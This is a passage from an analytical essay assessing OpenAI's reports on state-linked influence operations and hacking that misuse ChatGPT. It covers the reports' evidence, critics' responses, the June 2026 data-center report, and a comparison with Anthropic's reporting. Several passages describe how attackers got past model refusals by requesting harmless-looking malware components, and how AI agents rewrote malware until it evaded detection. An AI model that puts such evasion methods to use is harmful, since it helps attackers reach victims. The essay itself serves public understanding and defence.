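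The case hardest to reconcile with the message is "Dark Clark", the Russian operation that ran a fake research center in Latin America. According to their internal reports, the operators posed as an education authority in Lima in May 2026 and emailed schools instructions to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during World War II. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school had held such an event. After a Polish outlet picked up the story, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country, according to NPR.

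That politician's response is why OpenAI gave the operation its first Category 5 rating. According to Bot Mutiny, the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them using its models to create campaign content. They did use it for some forged leaks and audio scripts. Still, the scheme in Peru relied on a fake email address and a well-chosen historical grievance, which Russian operatives could have come up with long before ChatGPT.

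The operators' internal reports are also unreliable. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*, notes that they claimed credit for a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. Others had already linked that story to Politology, a Russian network, and OpenAI couldn't determine whether the same organization was behind Dark Clark. OpenAI did confirm that the articles about the school events had appeared and that the Polish politician had responded, but neither fact shows how many people changed their minds.

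Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that these operators had used AI as a shortcut and that "it helped get them caught". Similarly, in August 2026, OpenAI's investigation of some AI-generated social media posts had led it to the fake institute the posts were promoting.

Linvill took a different view of Bogus Bylines, whose Iranian operators used ChatGPT to improve their English articles and write pitches to editors. He thought AI had been valuable to them "above and beyond just being a shortcut", and that a few years earlier an Iranian operation would have struggled to write English that legitimate outlets would publish. The articles reached Category 4, while the operators' mass-produced social media comments stayed in Category 2.

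OpenAI said both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with some of the work made easier. That's true of their methods, but it understates the help with language. Having ChatGPT edit an article might save a fluent writer an hour, but for someone working mainly in Persian, it may determine whether a foreign editor accepts the article.

The evidence on hacking is weaker still, because OpenAI usually can't see what hackers do after they leave ChatGPT. In a case Nimmo and colleagues described in October 2025, the models refused a Russian-speaking developer's direct requests for malicious code. The developer asked for harmless-looking components instead and probably assembled them into malware elsewhere. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given the developer anything that wasn't available from public sources, but it could not verify what the developer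 did with the code.

Attackers may not need new capabilities to do harm. CyberAv3ngers, the suspected Iranian group in the October 2024 report, often exploits default or weak passwords on industrial equipment. Its earlier attacks included one on a water authority in Pennsylvania and another that disrupted water services in Ireland for two days. The group asked ChatGPT for default passwords, among other things. OpenAI was probably right that this gave the group no new capability, but an attacker can still get into a water system with a password that anyone can look up.

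The 2026 reports don't update OpenAI's reassuring October 2025 finding on hacking, since none of their case studies is about malware. The title of OpenAI's separate August post, on "critical cyber capabilities", suggests that its models now offer attackers more than limited help. The October 2025 finding applies to the models and hackers of that time, and isn't a reliable guide to those of late 2026.

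## How outsiders have received the reports

In *Propagandists are using AI too*, Goldstein and DiResta (2024) warmly welcomed OpenAI's first report on influence operations, but argued that such reporting should become the industry norm and that companies should share data alongside it. Both researchers study propaganda. Josh Goldstein worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and Renée DiResta managed research at the Stanford Internet Observatory.

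They started from the weak results of the campaigns that OpenAI and Meta had just disclosed. Most reached few real people, and some of the AI text looked like spam. Like Nimmo, they thought distribution was the hard part, since the accounts that drive public conversation usually belong to real people with large followings. Some well-funded governments, such as China's, secretly hire those people.

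Goldstein and DiResta wanted companies to "rightsize" the threat, because exaggerated warnings can make voters suspect a troll behind every post, which damages trust in elections even if the propagandists achieve nothing. They credited OpenAI with putting its assessment of impact up front. They didn't think the threat was negligible, though. Meta had just removed a network apparently connected to a political party in Bangladesh, with 3.4 million followers across 98 pages. They expected the case to get little attention because no American adversary was behind it.

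They were less satisfied with the evidence, because outsiders can learn only so much from a company's own description of an operation. Before Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company regularly released datasets of posts from fake accounts it had linked to governments. Meta shared data with outside partners before removing a network, and later opened an archive of removed content to researchers. Researchers can use such material to confirm or refute a company's findings. CSET, in its summary of the article, says the case highlights OpenAI's "commitment to transparency", but the article itself is less favorable.

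OpenAI has met the first half of the request by continuing to publish and to grade most influence operations for impact. But the series includes nothing like Twitter's datasets or Meta's archive, and researchers can't search screenshots for things OpenAI missed. Unlike tweets, which were already public, prompts come from private conversations and may contain details about victims. That's a reason not to release prompts in bulk, but it doesn't apply to the public posts that OpenAI matched to them.

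### What researchers can do with the cases

Academics use the reports as evidence of how attackers behave. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) drew their account of malicious use largely from reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They concluded that attackers use language models to work faster but, so far, "rarely for novel attacks".

Happe and colleagues also noted that OpenAI's June 2025 report had described attackers starting to look into AI-driven penetration testing, which means breaking into a computer system to find its weaknesses. JadePuffer, the first documented ransomware operation carried out entirely by a language model, followed about a year later. OpenAI had given a useful early warning in this case, but Happe and colleagues had to cite another source for JadePuffer itself.

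One well-documented case can show that something happens, but cases that the companies selected can't show that it happens rarely. Each company sees only its own models, and novel attacks may be harder to catch or riskier to publish. Agreement between three companies is weaker evidence than it seems if all three choose their cases in similar ways.

Anthropic has published a study that is closer to a proper sample, covering 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking. A dataset of that size should include routine cases as well as memorable ones, though it still leaves out everyone Anthropic failed to catch.

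OpenAI has occasionally offered an aggregate figure. In October 2025 it estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams "up to three times more often" than scammers use it for scams, according to the security news site CyberScoop. But scammers, unlike people checking a suspicious message, have reason to hide what they're doing, and any that OpenAI fails to recognize inflate the ratio.

### Intelligence or marketing?

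Security analysts disagree about whether the reports help anyone protect a company. In CSO Online's *Is attacker laziness enabled by genAI shortcuts making them easier to catch?*, Avivah Litan of the research firm Gartner responded to the June 2025 report by calling OpenAI's measures "reactive and very limited" and saying they came off as "a PR marketing move". She objected that OpenAI acts only after the misuse has happened, relies heavily on human labor and covers only its own models. She also thought attackers could easily change tactics to avoid detection.

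Outsiders have mostly criticized OpenAI's defenses rather than its decision to write about them. One case in the reports partly supports this criticism. A Russian-speaking developer signed up for ChatGPT with temporary email addresses, used each account for one conversation about a small improvement to some Windows malware, and then abandoned it. OpenAI still connected the accounts and banned them, but only after the developer had distributed the malware disguised as a popular video game tool.

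Jeremy Roberts of Info-Tech Research Group drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same report. He argued that attackers who put their whole workflow into ChatGPT are easier to catch, because OpenAI can see what they are doing and warn other companies. He advised security teams to load the domains, file fingerprints and techniques that AI companies disclose into their own systems. This is sound advice, but OpenAI's shorter 2026 releases contain very little of this information.

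Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem* describes a similar split among practitioners and mostly sides with the AI companies. Forrester concedes that the reports are marketing, since businesses hesitate to adopt AI they don't trust and may be reassured by reading about a company catching attackers. It still thinks security teams should read them, because only the AI companies can see how attackers use their models. Its suggested uses include briefing the board, arguing for a bigger budget and testing the company's own defenses. These are reasonable, but they don't require the reports to include threat indicators.

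The marketing motive is a good reason to be wary when OpenAI reports that its models gave attackers nothing new. But anyone can test whether a web address listed in the reports is malicious, so the motive is hardly a reason to doubt those findings.

Other critics expect the reports to become less informative. Schneier (2025), in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, called them a "brief window", predicting that attackers would run models on their own computers by the following year. *AI propaganda factories*, from TechLetters, argues that serious operations won't appear in periodic threat reports because AI companies can so easily detect and shut down users of hosted models.

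So far, this is only partly right. The Chinese campaign against Japan's prime minister did involve local models. But the "Dark Clark" operators were still using ChatGPT in 2026, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected Russian espionage group that relied on Claude for much of its work.

### The June 2026 report on data centers

OpenAI's report of June 10, 2026, drew the sharpest criticism because OpenAI had a stake in the subject. The report described two clusters of probably Chinese accounts, one of which was attacking the data centers that AI companies need. Users in both clusters wrote prompts in simplified Chinese and hid their location, since OpenAI doesn't offer its models in China.

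OpenAI named the first cluster "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators asked for comments and comic strips about data centers raising Americans' electricity bills from late 2025 to early 2026, according to the technology site TechSpot. Some comics were about capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays power plants to be available when demand peaks, and drew on a legitimate regional newspaper's reporting. Accounts on X posted the material alongside links to real news stories. One of their hashtags was #datacentersuccess, even though the campaign opposed data centers.

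The same operators also targeted Chinese people abroad. They asked the models for insults aimed at Li Ying, a dissident known as "Teacher Li", but the models refused to write personal attacks on him. They posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and clerks, to encourage a former Chinese police officer there to talk about America's "dark side". OpenAI thought this tactic was new.

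The second cluster, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons criticizing American tariffs and technology policy. Its operators told ChatGPT to depict President Trump but not China's leader, Xi Jinping. One cartoon, described in Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026), showed Trump swinging a mallet labeled "Tech Dominance" at a wall labeled "Global Future". OpenAI thought the users' vocabulary was consistent with ties to China's public security system but could not establish which institution they worked for.

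OpenAI linked this cluster to X accounts that had been claiming since late 2025 that their ChatGPT data had been compromised. None of those accounts seems to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so the link rests on their behavior. They repeatedly amplified the cluster's accounts, and once, accounts from both groups quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. All the accounts quoting it were new and had few or no followers. This is decent evidence of coordination. However, readers have only OpenAI's word that the claims were "entirely false", and OpenAI has an interest in denying them because they would hurt the company.

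OpenAI put the tariffs campaign in Category 1 on the Breakout Scale, and most of the posts it found got little or no reaction. It published no rating for the data center campaign, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports ratings of 1 and 2 for the two campaigns. A 2 would fit the first cluster, which posted on several platforms. OpenAI found no sign that either campaign had reached many real people.

Prominent people were already blaming China for opposition to data centers before OpenAI published its report. Kevin O'Leary, a television personality who had invested in a giant data center project in Utah, accused two local organizations of working for the Chinese government. Both denied it, according to WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*. The week before the report, the Republican chairman of the House energy committee asked for a briefing on Chinese influence in the debate. In Axios' *China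 fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026), published five days before the report, critics of data centers accused the industry of using China as a bogeyman.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Adds Fuel to Republican Drive to Label Anti-Data Center Movement* called the report a "convenient narrative" for developers facing local opposition. Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026), in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, expected it to fuel claims of foreign meddling. TechSpot objected to OpenAI's wording that the accounts were "claiming" data centers raised electricity prices, because Bloomberg had found that prices near data centers had risen, in places by as much as 267 percent.

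OpenAI has a clear interest in the debate. In August, when the company was expanding its Stargate data center project, *‘Clearly, people hate data centers’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that remark by its chief executive, Sam Altman.

OpenAI had answered some of these objections in advance. It called the debate legitimate and wrote that the operators had exploited existing concerns. "This was not a case of an influence operation creating a debate," Nimmo told reporters. CyberScoop pointed out that OpenAI "is not a neutral party", but also noted that the report doesn't attribute public opposition to foreign propaganda. Any truth in the posts doesn't excuse the operators for posing as Americans.

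Independent research also suggests that any Chinese campaign was small. Linvill, the Clemson researcher, said in the WNYC article that his team hadn't "found much", and that Chinese state media seemed more interested in promoting China's own data centers. He couldn't rule out secret payments to influencers, but thought the people discussing the issue were sincere. A Gallup poll had found that 71 percent of Americans opposed data centers in their communities, although a Harvard/MIT poll cited by Axios found only 32 percent opposed to local ones.

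These caveats don't explain why OpenAI devoted most of a report to such a small campaign. OpenAI argues that the campaign revealed what Chinese operators intend. It compared the attacks on its reputation to a 2022 campaign in which the Spamouflage network denigrated Lynas, a rare earths company planning a plant in Texas. China's five-year plans had prioritized first rare earths and later AI. The parallel is plausible, but it also presents OpenAI as a national asset under foreign attack.

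OpenAI may not have timed the report for political effect, since one was due around June anyway, but it did choose the theme. Some news coverage dropped the report's careful wording. The headline of Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) suggests that the accounts affected public opposition, which OpenAI had not found. Goldstein and DiResta had warned about this sort of exaggeration.

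Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, had made a broader objection a year earlier in Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *OpenAI Does a Sinophobia*, where she criticized an NPR story about the June 2025 report that cited only OpenAI. She argued that such coverage lets OpenAI pose as a defender against China, which helps it lobby against regulation and distracts from its responsibility for the technology. She also thought the coverage minimized other harms, such as fraud. That last criticism is fairer of the news story than of OpenAI's reports, which do cover scams.

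Bender's complaint about surveillance is harder to answer. OpenAI can examine what people type into ChatGPT without a warrant, and its case studies depend on doing so. In June 2026, for example, it summarized a strategy document that the Chinese operators had uploaded. The reports at least show other users that OpenAI does this, but OpenAI doesn't say in them how often it investigates people who turn out to have done nothing wrong.

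### How Anthropic's reporting compares

Other AI companies now publish similar reports. Happe and colleagues used Google's, among others, in finding that AI mostly saves attackers time.

Anthropic's report of September 2026 is much broader than OpenAI's June release. It covers hacking, influence operations, surveillance, scams, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation between December 2025 and August 2026. It is also more technical. For the suspected Russian espionage group, Anthropic names malware for Windows, Android and iPhones, gives one operator's online handle and includes a section of indicators. According to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, the report also contains snippets of malicious code and prompts, which OpenAI usually paraphrases.

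In the Russian case, Anthropic identified more than 20 target organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group's AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, kept rewriting the malware until it went undetected. This also suggests a limit to published indicators. If other attackers work this way, a file fingerprint may be out of date before a company can publish it. Descriptions of how a group behaves should last longer.

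Anthropic also tries to estimate "uplift", meaning how much more harm attackers did with AI than they would have without it, by considering the speed, scale and depth of their work. In one case, hackers suspected of links to the extortion group ShinyHunters went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. But Anthropic doesn't say how long the same people would have taken without Claude. Its statement that such campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier is an expert judgment rather than a measurement.

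Anthropic concludes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", which sounds very different from OpenAI's message about efficiency. The two are partly compatible, since one person can do a team's work if AI saves enough labor. The reports also cover different periods. Happe and colleagues describe a marked improvement in models' hacking abilities around November 2025, just after OpenAI's October report and just before the period Anthropic covers.

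Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse", but it has commercial interests too. It reports that, apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, which helps Anthropic because it sells access to them. Anthropic says it publishes because it has a responsibility to disclose misuse of its services. It also hopes to help other developers recognize similar patterns and give governments and civil society a clearer view of new threats. OpenAI named much the same audiences in June, but presented its work as part of a struggle against "totalitarianism with AI characteristics".
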